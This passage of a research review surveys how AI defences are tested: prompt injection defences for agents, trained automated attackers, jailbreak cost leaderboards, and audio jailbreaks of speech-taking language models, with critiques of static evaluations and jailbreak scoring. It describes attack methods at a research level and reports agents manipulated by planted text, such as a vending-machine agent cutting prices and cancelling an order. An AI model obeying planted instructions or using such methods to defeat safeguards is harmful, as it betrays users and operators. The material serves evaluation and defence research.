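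Some designers of the broken defences knew the history well. David Wagner, who had attacked speech recognisers with Carlini, co-wrote both StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Chawin Sitawarin, another of StruQ's designers, built and ran the search attack in the re-test.

### How far the results reach

GPT-5 Mini held up better than the other models. The search succeeded on it between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would have raised these rates, but they didn't show it. Without any defence, the search succeeded 75% of the time, while the benchmark's own fixed texts never worked. A developer who put any of the seven add-on defences around GPT-5 Mini and tested it with those texts would have measured a 0% success rate and might have credited the defence.

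The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to find out whether each defence works. They count a defence as broken even if breaking it takes a day on a cluster of graphics cards. Someone defending a commercial product may care more about how much computation an attack needs, as did the researchers who proposed limiting the attacker's computation in 2023. But most of these defences took little computation to break. Where the search succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success was between 14 and 46 against a defended Gemini and between 38 and 110 against GPT-5 Mini.

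A second limit is that the team mostly tested defences one at a time, while companies stack them. They report that their attacks also beat several guardrails at once, but give no separate figures. They did test some pairs by adding the other defences to MetaSecAlign's model. PIGuard cut the search attack's success rate from 96% to 64%, and Model Armor cut it to 82%. The other detectors made almost no difference. So stacking helped a little in some cases, though PIGuard also halved the number of ordinary tasks the model completed. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a useful but limited layer, because detectors are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

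On the 29 scenarios that both the automated search and the human contestants tried, the search succeeded in 69% and the contestants in all of them. But a scenario counted as a success for the contestants if any one of them succeeded, and up to several hundred had tried, while the search had a single run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Together, the contestants also needed fewer queries. These results suggest that in 2025 one run of the search was about as good as one strong contestant and much worse than the contestants as a group.

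Even the crowd almost always failed against GPT-5 in one travel scenario, where the success rate rounds to 0.0% with or without a detector. In another scenario, 28.8% of submissions beat an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash and 43.7% beat the same model with Spotlighting. Contestants may have reused a trick from one version on the other, so the higher rate doesn't prove that Spotlighting did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

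Others had run such tests on language models before Nasr and colleagues. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that another group's adaptive attacks from early 2025 succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of the eight agent defences it tried. Microsoft also ran a public contest, and *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports that contestants broke its defences without being able to read the model's replies. The October paper by Nasr and colleagues was broader, and its co-authors included people from three leading developers.

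### Keeping planted text away from decisions

The team deliberately left out one class of defence, which includes CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich proposed in 2025. In CaMeL, a language model turns the user's request into a plan before reading any outside text, and the system then carries out the plan step by step. A second model can read an email and extract a date or an address, but it cannot add a step to the plan. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before using it in an action.

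Suppose a user asks for a summary of today's email. The plan has steps for reading and summarising but none for sending, so a planted instruction to forward the messages to a stranger won't work, however persuasive it is. The language model still mixes commands and data, but the software around it prevents this from changing which steps run. Engineers stop SQL injection in a similar way.

Nasr and colleagues skipped such designs because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. That is a fair reason, though five of the 14 researchers had also worked on CaMeL. They don't consider these designs a complete solution, because many useful requests, such as "do whatever this email asks", need a plan that depends on what the email contains. The system then has to refuse or give up some of its protection. They suggest testing the designs on such requests. The approach also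 doesn't protect against jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user and writes the request that the plan is based on.

Other designs restrict the agent's actions less, and the evidence on them is still thin. Damianakis and Psounis took attacks that had worked on an undefended agent and replayed them unchanged against each of three such defences. Of 351 attacks, 7.7% still worked against Progent, 2.6% against DRIFT and 8.3% against ROPE. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by 18 to 32 percentage points with the defences in place. The researchers call these attack success rates a lower bound because the test was static. Attacks written by coding assistants may succeed more often. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, describes assistants such as Claude Code reading the source code of Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT and writing attacks tailored to them, which raised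 success rates by up to 50% to 60%.

### How developers test now

The companies that build the leading models have largely accepted the argument for adaptive tests. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Damianakis and Psounis quote, Anthropic warns that "Fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security". The phrase "a false sense of security" also appears in the title of the 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients.

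Google rewards its automated attacker for finding new kinds of manipulation rather than rewording old ones, and a result in its Gemini 4 report shows why. When testers let an adaptive attacker make 150 attempts at each of a set of scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 60% of them. When they restricted the attacker to a single technique, the model resisted in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique too but evidently used its attempts on others, so the 60% depended as much on the attacker's choice of techniques as on the model.

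Training has similar gaps. According to Damianakis and Psounis, after Anthropic taught early versions of a model to recognise planted instructions in tool results, those versions became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that the user had pasted in.

Anthropic's published success rates are now very low. Digital Applied (2026), in a summary of the June 2026 system card, gives 0.41% for adaptive prompt injections against Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks and 2.09% for the older Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. How reassuring such a number is depends on what it counts. If 0.41% were the chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 of them would succeed at least once with probability

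$$1 - (1 - 0.0041)^{200} \approx 0.56.$$

If it is the share of scenarios that fell within 200 attempts, the model is far stronger.

### An attacker trained for the job

OpenAI went furthest in automating the attacker. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a model they trained to attack other models, with some ordinary training mixed in to preserve its general abilities. Milad Nasr is among the co-authors, and Eric Wallace led the 2019 work on universal triggers for GPT-2.

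Training pits an attacker against several defenders. In each round, the attacker receives a goal, such as making an agent leak private data, and one place where it may plant text, such as a single search result. It can try drafts on the defender, see how the defender reacts, and revise them. The attacker earns a reward if its final text works and stays within the rules, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks.

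In early runs with only one defender, the attacker settled on a narrow set of tricks. With nine, it learned to look for the weaknesses of whichever model it faced, and attacks made for one defender often failed on the others. The full training run used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the corresponding stage of a production model.

To compare GPT-Red with people, the team took scenarios from a public prompt injection contest held in late 2025 and had models write new attacks on GPT-5.1 to replace the contestants' own. OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 did about as well as the contestants when it had one attempt and no access to the target. It did better with access, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that managed a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50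 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and to cancel another customer's order.

This is the best evidence that automated attackers have caught up with human ones, and it is fairly strong for prompt injection. In the 2025 re-test, a single run of the search roughly matched one good contestant. Less than a year later, GPT-Red, a trained attacker, clearly beat the average contest entry. But GPT-Red had an advantage over contestants because it had been trained against a range of OpenAI's earlier models. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. They also trained it less on jailbreaks and long conversations, where human red teamers did much better than automated attacks in 2024. Nobody has yet shown that automated attacks match human ones for jailbreaks.

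OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. When GPT-Red attacked the new model in the contest scenarios, it succeeded less than 4% of the time, and the texts that people had written in 2025 no longer worked. Both figures deserve some caution, because replaying old contest entries is a static test, and GPT-Red was the attacker the model had been trained to resist. R2D2 had also resisted the attack it was trained on, but then failed against a different style of prompt.

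OpenAI tried to check for this by keeping whole types of task and classes of successful attack out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted 89% of attacks in the easiest of these held-out sets, but only just over 50% in the hardest. That is a much larger improvement on unfamiliar attacks than R2D2 achieved. The team had chosen attacks already known to work, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

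### Benchmarks that fight back

Academic benchmarks have also begun to include attackers that respond to the target. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, Jain, Hartmann and Li used language models to attack agents in 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first message, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time after 15 rounds in which the attacker could read each reply and change its approach.

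Some of that increase may come from repeated attempts rather than adaptation. An attacker who makes 15 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance, will succeed at least once about 14% of the time without learning anything. A comparison with 15 unrelated attempts would separate the two effects. The benchmark gives clearer evidence that testing with one attacker is not enough. Pooling three attacking models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also scored about the same overall, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attackers succeeded against Opus 60% of the time and against GPT-5.4 only 7% of the time.

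Damianakis and Psounis built an attacker, *AutoPI*, mainly to produce varied attacks. It works through a catalogue of 132 ways of phrasing a planted instruction, has a language model write one for each, and reworks the failures using a judge's feedback. The researchers compared this with the more usual strategy of improving one text that already works fairly well. Both versions had 529 attempts per scenario against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. The usual strategy broke 67.0% of the scenarios using 20 of the catalogue's 34 main techniques, while working through the catalogue broke only 42.9% but used 31. A developer would prefer the usual strategy for finding out whether a model can fail, and the catalogue for producing training data that covers many kinds of failure.

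Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, was much harder to attack. *AutoPI* broke 6 of 97 scenarios, and two rival attackers, both trained in advance, broke 5 each. The abstract describes this as a success rate 20% to 50% higher than that of other recent attackers, but the difference is one or two scenarios. The benchmark's fixed text broke 4 scenarios with a single attempt at each, so hundreds of adaptive attempts added only two. Haiku 5.5 may have few weaknesses of this kind left, or all these attackers may be searching in the wrong places; the results fit both explanations. With an image classifier, a tester could check the attack by raising the permitted distortion until it had to succeed. The nearest equivalent here is to confirm that the same attacker works on weaker models, as it did on Qwen.

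### What it costs to jailbreak a released model

For jailbreaks, some testers have started to report effort along with success. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to break a system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Davies (2025) said that the institute had broken every system it tested, but that for some models the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Questions about biological misuse took longer than other harmful requests, which suggests that developers had concentrated their safeguards there. A model's capability was only weakly related to how well it resisted jailbreaks ($R^2 = 0.097$).

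Every defence fails in the end, so the useful comparison is how much harder each one makes the attack. Working time measures this here, as extra decibels did in the second test of the speech detector. Hours are a cruder measure than decibels because they depend on who is attacking and what that person learned from the previous model.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, estimates the cost in dollars. For the July 2026 *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. A program generated 1,000 random combinations of these techniques, and an experienced red teamer chose another 500. They tested the combinations on requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and about cyberattacks. They call a combination a universal jailbreak if it works on more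 than 75% of the requests in at least one of these domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

The red teamer had not tuned the combinations to any particular model, yet more than three-quarters of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. Human knowledge helped in selecting techniques that tend to work, and the resulting combinations mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search. Timm and colleagues' automated scoring system missed nearly a quarter of the real jailbreaks in a human-checked sample, so the counts for the two weaker models are probably too low.

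This is a static test. Timm and colleagues left out every method that adjusts an attack to the target's responses, because running such a search for each model and request would have cost too much. They write that those methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. The leaderboard is therefore much firmer evidence about the models that did badly than about those that did well. A successful attack proves a weakness whatever kind of test finds it, so Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were certainly easy to jailbreak in July 2026. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker using this toolkit would probably have to spend at least $14,000, but one who adapts might need more or less.

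FAR.AI says much the same in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Fixed attacks are still useful for comparing models, since every model faces the same ones, though criticism of static tests can obscure this. It is a mistake to use the results as evidence that a model is safe. Even so, two models withstood 1,500 combinations of known techniques, which would have been surprising two years earlier. The result may have surprised FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave. He had worked on robustness for a decade and was until recently rather pessimistic about such defences, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

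Such rankings go out of date quickly. The security company F5 runs its own leaderboard, and its August edition, *Capability is closing the open-closed gap. Security is not* (2026), also put Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* put two other Claude models in the top two places and Grok 4.7 third.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

A month before FAR.AI's tests, Fable 5 was taken off the market because of a jailbreak. Anthropic sells its most capable models in two forms. Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is the same model with fewer restrictions for approved organisations. According to Anthropic's *Fable safeguards jailbreak framework*, Fable's safeguards block tasks security professionals do every day, such as penetration testing, until the company can better control who gets access.

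Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred people who were not US citizens from using either form of the model. Anthropic could not sort its users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* attributes the ban to a cybersecurity jailbreak. According to F5's *Adversarial tales*, Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that every deployed model has some like it. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that when one researcher presented examples, the company said some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only public information. But 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* reports that 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, already held eleven.

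The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that passes suspicious coding requests to an older model. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in question in more than 99% of tests, and admits that it also catches some legitimate requests. A similar figure, 99.8%, was reported in 2016 for a detector of hidden voice commands, which did much worse on a kind of attack it had not learned from. Anthropic's figure does not measure how well the classifier would stop new techniques, and finding that out would require at least tests by an attacker who knows about the classifier.

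## 2024 to 2026: attacks through sound return with speech-taking language models

In 2024, researchers began to publish jailbreaks for language models that take speech as input. Attackers could again use gradients to alter a recording sample by sample, as they had with speech recognisers. A team defending one of these models faces much the same attacks that speech researchers studied from 2017 on, and cannot use the difficulty of searching over text to excuse weak tests. These models are therefore the most direct way to check whether researchers had forgotten the earlier lessons.

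### Speech without a transcript

In early voice assistants built on language models, a recogniser transcribed the user's words, the language model answered in text, and another program read the answer aloud. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* that this design loses information such as tone of voice and adds delay. Newer systems, called audio language models, feed the sound into the language model without transcribing it first.

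An audio encoder, often the one from OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, turns the recording into a series of features. In one design, a small network called an adapter converts these features into embeddings like those of words. A second design replaces each stretch of sound with an entry from a fixed list of audio tokens, which the language model learns as extra vocabulary. Some models combine the two. Much like the rounding defences of 2018, the step that chooses a token has no useful gradient, but Chen and colleagues successfully attacked models of all these designs.

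An audio language model produces no transcript that a text filter could check. Transcribing the speech first only partly helps, according to *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which tested this on the open model Qwen2-Audio. Putting Whisper in front of the model cut the rate of unsafe answers from 42.5% to 3.2% on a benchmark of dialogues between several speakers. The rate hardly changed on a second benchmark, and it rose from 16.7% to 31.1% on a third, which included disguised wording and several languages. Transcription preserves tricks in the wording, and the model may even understand them better as clean text.

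### Old routes and new ones

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks into four classes by the point at which they act. The table lists the closest earlier attacks beside each class.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Closest earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The words, for example by adding a role-play | Text jailbreaks |
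| Acoustic | Accent, emotion, apparent age or speaking style | None among the attacks on recognisers |
| Signal | The waveform, with optimised noise or ordinary effects such as echo | Altered recordings from 2018 onwards |
| Embedding | The model's internal representation of the sound | Embedding attacks on text models |

Signal attacks have changed least. In *SPIRIT* (2025), Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues applied projected gradient descent, the standard image attack of 2017, to two open models that share Whisper's encoder. The attack succeeded on 79% of harmful requests with Qwen2-Audio and 92% with LLaMA-Omni, while random noise never worked. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) returns to inaudible delivery, known since DolphinAttack in 2017, and tests it at several distances and noise levels.

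The acoustic attacks are new because speech recognisers had no refusals to get around. An audio language model may refuse a request spoken in one voice but answer the same words spoken in another. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) reports that adjusting the spoken delivery raised an existing attack's success rate on GPT-4o Realtime from 87% to 96% on one set of requests.

A single change in how a request is spoken may do little, however. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried 50 ordinary recordings of harmful requests on Qwen2-Audio, and one got a harmful answer. Two of 50 did with a laughing tone, and none of 50 did with a celebrity's accent. An attacker who can try many changes has a better chance.

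Most of these attacks are jailbreaks, but Chen and colleagues studied prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a recording that someone else asks a model to process. They hijacked 13 models with average success rates of 79% to 96%, and made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft take unauthorised actions. As with the hidden voice commands of 2016, the user must not notice the instructions. This attack is harder in one respect, because the model's response depends on the user's request as well as the recording, and the attacker does not know what the user will ask.

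### Ten open models under the same tests

Several teams built benchmarks for audio jailbreaks in 2025. *Audio Jailbreak* (2025) provides adversarial recordings and a toolkit for altering them. *JALMBench* (2025) calls rival benchmarks too narrow because each covered only altered sound or only languages and accents. Papers still used different models, requests and numbers of attempts, so their success rates were not comparable.

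Feng and colleagues ran representative attacks under one protocol. They turned 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a text benchmark, into synthetic speech and gave the audio files to ten open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Three attacks reworded the request. Two others used 20 versions of each audio file, and the attack was counted as a success if any version got a harmful answer.

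They tried two defences, a classifier called VoiceShield that blocks recordings it labels as harmful before they reach the model, and a written instruction to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The table gives averages over the ten models, and its first six rows are attack success rates.

| | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
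| Text-style jailbreak, read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful request among harmless ones | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Best of 20 voices and languages | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Best of 20 sound effects | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield nearly eliminated the openly worded jailbreaks but had almost no effect on the search over voices. The prompt worked against every attack, but the models refused almost half of the harmless requests when it was used. Harmless requests in this benchmark often touch on sensitive subjects, such as a story whose main character uses heroin, so the models would probably refuse everyday questions less often.

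The models always chose their most likely next token, so playing them one recording 20 times should have gained nothing, and the rise from 7.1% to 45.8% came from the variations. But the search also translated the requests into nine other languages, and only about one recording in seven was in English, so the result mixes the effects of voice and language. VoiceShield may have failed because it copes badly with other languages rather than with unusual delivery.

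Results also varied widely between models. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded least often on MOSS-Audio-4B, at 5.3% on average, but it also refused 56% of harmless requests. Voxtral Small refused only 1% of harmless requests but complied with 54% of harmful ones. The defensive prompt sometimes made an attack more effective. On Voxtral Small, hiding a harmful request among harmless ones succeeded 39% of the time without the prompt and 50% with it.

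Feng and colleagues also measured delay, from preparing the recording to judging the answer. A plain request took 3.3 seconds, a role-play 11.9 and the search over voices 74.8. They call role-play the most practical threat and the search a better measure of the worst case. But 75 seconds would hardly deter a determined attacker, and most of that time goes on making recordings in advance. The main drawback of these defences is refused requests rather than delay. VoiceShield added only 0.14 seconds to a request, and it saved time when it blocked one because the model no longer had to write an answer.

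Other tests of defensive prompts found a similar trade-off. Lin and colleagues adapted AdaShield, a prompt designed for models that take images, to three recent audio models. Refusals of harmless requests rose from at most 1% to about 55%. In *SpeechJBB* (2026), which uses speech that switches between languages, a defensive prompt helped modestly but made the models worse on harmless requests. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025) put a spoken safety instruction before each recording. This lowered the attack success rate on every model, but the rates remained "concerningly high".

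Feng and colleagues ran only static attacks, so an attacker who knew about VoiceShield or the prompt would probably do better than the attacks in the table. They also played no sounds through the air and tested no closed commercial systems, whose extra safeguards could change the results in either direction.

### Where one attack acts

A defender might hope to find and remove the part of a sound that carries the jailbreak. ALMGuard, a 2025 defence, is based on a related idea. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that ALMGuard's designers found that models rely on particular frequencies for safety judgements and on others for understanding speech.

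Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, examined AdvWave-P, an attack on Qwen2-Audio that adds optimised noise to a spoken request. The attack raised the success rate on 520 harmful requests from 0.8% to 76.7%. The team then split the noise into eight frequency bands, removed one band at a time and tested the model again. Without the highest band, the success rate fell to 5.4%.

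The jailbreak seemed to depend on high frequencies largely because of where the researchers drew the band boundaries. The bands contained different amounts of the noise's energy, and energy alone predicted their ranking almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.95). When the researchers redrew the boundaries so that each of the eight bands held an equal share of the energy, removing any one band cut the success rate to between 7% and 16%.

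When Chen and colleagues divided the noise into 16 bands of equal energy, removing a narrow band just below 8,000 hertz had the largest effect. They treat this result as unresolved because they had no matched control for it. Suppressing the noise at the frequencies that ALMGuard selects left an attack success rate of 15%, compared with an average of 17% for randomly selected frequencies with the same energy. They call this inconclusive because ALMGuard adds a protective signal at those frequencies rather than filtering them.

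Removing a frequency band from a finished attack is a static test, because the attacker does not adapt to the removal. In a pilot with 20 requests, the team optimised the noise again but allowed it only in certain parts of the sound. With the noise limited to a single band, the attack succeeded on 0% or 25% of requests, depending on the band, and with two bands together it succeeded on 40%. With a random half of all the time and frequency components, it succeeded on 86% on average. A filter that stops existing recordings could therefore still let an attacker make new ones that work.

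The audit also looked for a layer of the network where the attack takes effect. In later layers, changes in the model's internal state corresponded more closely to how much each band mattered, but this does not show that those layers cause the effect. A test on 12 requests, which replaced the internal state one layer at a time, did not identify a responsible layer.

Chen and colleagues checked their model judge against one person's labels for 120 of the attacked responses. The judge wrongly counted 2 of 21 harmless responses as jailbreaks, a rate of 0.095, and missed 13 of 99 real ones, a rate of 0.131. Correcting the measured success rate for both errors gives

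$$\frac{0.767 - 0.095}{1 - 0.095 - 0.131} \approx 0.87.$$

With so few labels, the true figure could be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. The same correction turns a measured rate of 5% into a negative number, so the judge's error rates must differ between strong and weakened attacks. The team therefore left the other figures uncorrected.

### How the defence papers tested themselves

Feng and colleagues list 13 defences for audio language models. Two of them, *SPIRIT* and *SARSteer*, counter jailbreaks by changing the model's internal activations while it runs. *AEGIS*, from September 2026, is a later defence of the same kind. For each of these three papers, the count here records whether it tested an attacker who adapts to the defence, played sounds through the air, had people listen to the attacks, and discussed the earlier attacks on speech recognisers.

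None of the three did any of these things. They are a small sample of one type of defence, so the result can't be generalised to the whole field, but the details closely resemble the mistakes of 2018.

*SPIRIT* finds the neurons that the attacker's noise disturbs most and overwrites their activations with those from a clean recording. Djanibekov and colleagues report that it stops up to 99% of attacks. They say they assumed "a highly capable attacker who can backpropagate through the target model", but the attacker computed gradients only through the undefended model.

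For the security test, they also gave the defence the recording from before the attack, which a real system would not have. When they measured how useful the model remained, they instead used a noise-reduction program to approximate the clean recording, so the security and usefulness figures describe two different systems. The noise-reduction program alone stopped 99.2% of the same attacks, but it made the model's answers worse. Smoothing and filtering had also looked good against static attacks on speech recognisers, and then failed against adaptive ones.

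*SARSteer* pushes the model's activations towards refusal, after removing the part of that push that would also affect harmless requests. An appendix reports tests under "adaptive attacks", but Lin and colleagues adapted these attacks to audio and do not describe tuning them to the defence. On undefended Qwen2-Audio, their gradient attack succeeded 24.4% of the time, less than half the 51.6% success rate of the unaltered recordings.

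Lin and colleagues attribute the attack's low success rate to the added noise, which made the speech harder to understand. They may be right, but an optimised attack should find changes that help, and Djanibekov and colleagues had reached 79% on the same model, with different requests. Because the attack was so weak, cutting its success rate to 6.0% is little evidence that *SARSteer* works. A spoken version of the GCG suffix was also weak, succeeding 14.0% of the time on a model that answered 15.6% of harmful questions without it. In the most informative test, a language model reworded 50 requests, and *SARSteer* cut the success rate from 58% to 10%.

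Human annotators checked the scoring by labelling 500 of the models' responses, and they agreed with the model judge on 90.8% of them. They did not check whether a listener would notice an attack.

*AEGIS* starts from the finding that a model's middle layers often still distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one after a jailbreak has succeeded. A small classifier reads those layers and, when it detects a risk, switches on added components that make refusal more likely. Across six models and three benchmarks, unsafe answers fell from 17.9% to 0.4%. When Liao and colleagues left the tested benchmark out of training, the average rate of unsafe answers was 2.6%. This is a better test than most, but on Voxtral Small more than half of the jailbreaks in two of the benchmarks still worked. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 6.3 percentage points, from about 17% to 23%. Liao and colleagues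 call this increase marginal in their abstract.

Liao and colleagues state that they did not test adaptive attacks on *AEGIS*. The obvious adaptive attack would try to get a harmful answer while keeping the classifier's risk score low. Speech researchers had run tests with two such goals since 2018, and had learned that a small mistake can easily make such a test fail.

Liao and colleagues also re-tested four earlier audio defences on Qwen2-Audio. ALMGuard and two others gave little protection, and on some benchmarks the model did worse with them than without. *SARSteer* helped on all three benchmarks but raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 41.6 percentage points. Liao and colleagues had retrained the defences on their own data and had little reason to tune them well, so the defences might do better in a fairer comparison. One of the four, described in *Reshaping Representation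 Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025), was designed only for plain harmful questions, and that paper warns that jailbreaks remain a risk.

People who study attacks on these models have drawn more on the earlier work. Chen, Wang and colleagues built their prompt injection on audio adversarial examples and discuss how the two problems differ. The frequency audit cites Carlini and Wagner's attack, the work on psychoacoustic hiding and the temporal dependency detector. *Sirens' Whisper* includes a study with human listeners. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) reports that MP3 compression and other older audio defences weakened its attack but left a success rate above 20%. By contrast, the survey by Feng and colleagues mentions that early jailbreaks adapted noise attacks from speech recognition, but cites no such attack from before 2024. The earlier work was easy to find, and others studying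 the same models were using it, so the gaps in the three defence papers look more like neglect than lost knowledge.

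## Why jailbreaks are harder to search for and to score

Careless testing only partly explains the weak tests. Testing a defence against jailbreaks is also harder than testing a speech defence was in 2018. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the field has moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Two of the co-authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had broken many of the earlier defences.

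### The two tasks side by side

| | Attack on a speech recogniser, about 2018 | Jailbreak of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One exact transcript | A "harmful" answer, with no agreed definition |
| Input | Sound samples, which can change by tiny amounts | Tokens, which the attacker must swap whole |
| Limit on the change | A distortion in decibels | None |
| Access | Usually an open model with gradients | Often a closed model that changes without notice |
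| Check for success | A program compares two strings | A person or a model judge reads the answer |

Access is the weakest of these five differences, because Google and Amazon also kept their speech recognisers closed, and a jailbreak tester can choose an open model. The other four are hard to avoid.

Rando and colleagues attribute the missing limit on prompts to the attacker's goal. An attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog has achieved nothing, because "dog" is now the right answer. Image researchers therefore had to limit changes to the input so that the right answer stayed the same, and speech researchers did too. A harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt was, so the goal of a jailbreak implies no such limit. Testers therefore have no common scale and face some odd borderline cases. For example, if a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat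 it, the output is harmful but the user has learned nothing.

Even the lists of forbidden requests are unreliable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 requests that another team had used to compare 17 jailbreaks. Without any jailbreak, models answered between 31% and 52% of them. One of the supposedly harmful requests asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering one of the ten requests about political activities and plainly allowed answering two, while the other seven were borderline.

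Other lists have different faults. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) report in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that AdvBench, a popular set of 520 requests, includes 24 for bomb-making instructions. HarmBench, another standard set, includes requests for copyrighted text. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that some developers never trained their models to withhold such text. A model can therefore score worse on robustness because its developer made a different choice about copyright.

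### The opening phrase as a stand-in

Carlini and Wagner could minimise a loss that measured how far the recogniser's output was from the transcript they wanted. Nobody has a formula for how harmful a reply is, so GCG, a suffix attack from 2023, instead raises the probability that the model's reply begins with a phrase of agreement.

This can lead the search to the wrong prompt. Suppose one suffix makes the model open with the phrase 90% of the time, but only 20% of those replies give a useful answer. A second suffix produces the phrase 40% of the time, and 80% of those replies are useful. The second suffix is the better attack because it produces the phrase and a useful answer 32% of the time, compared with 18% for the first, but the search selects the first. The loss also does not reward a prompt that gets a full answer with a different opening.

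Early studies searched for prompts that made the model sound agreeable. They then counted an attack as successful whenever the reply did not begin with a stock refusal, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes. Neither the search nor the scoring took into account what the model had told the attacker.

### Empty compliance

Souly and colleagues became suspicious of a paper that reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. They repeated the attack, read the complete replies and found most of them vacuous or incoherent. They then built a judge, StrongREJECT, that asks a language model three things about each reply: whether it is a refusal, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The score is

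$$(1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2},$$

with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A rambling reply that rates 0.25 for specificity and 0.5 for conviction scores 0.375. A search for refusal phrases would give it full marks.

To compare judges, the team had five paid labellers rate 1,361 replies from four models, covering 17 jailbreaks. The average error in the table is the judge's score minus the human score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how closely the judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 matched the labellers' ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

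| Judge | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.846 |

Searching for refusal phrases overstated jailbreak success by almost half the scale, and a researcher who used it to pick the best jailbreak would have tended to pick one of the worse ones.

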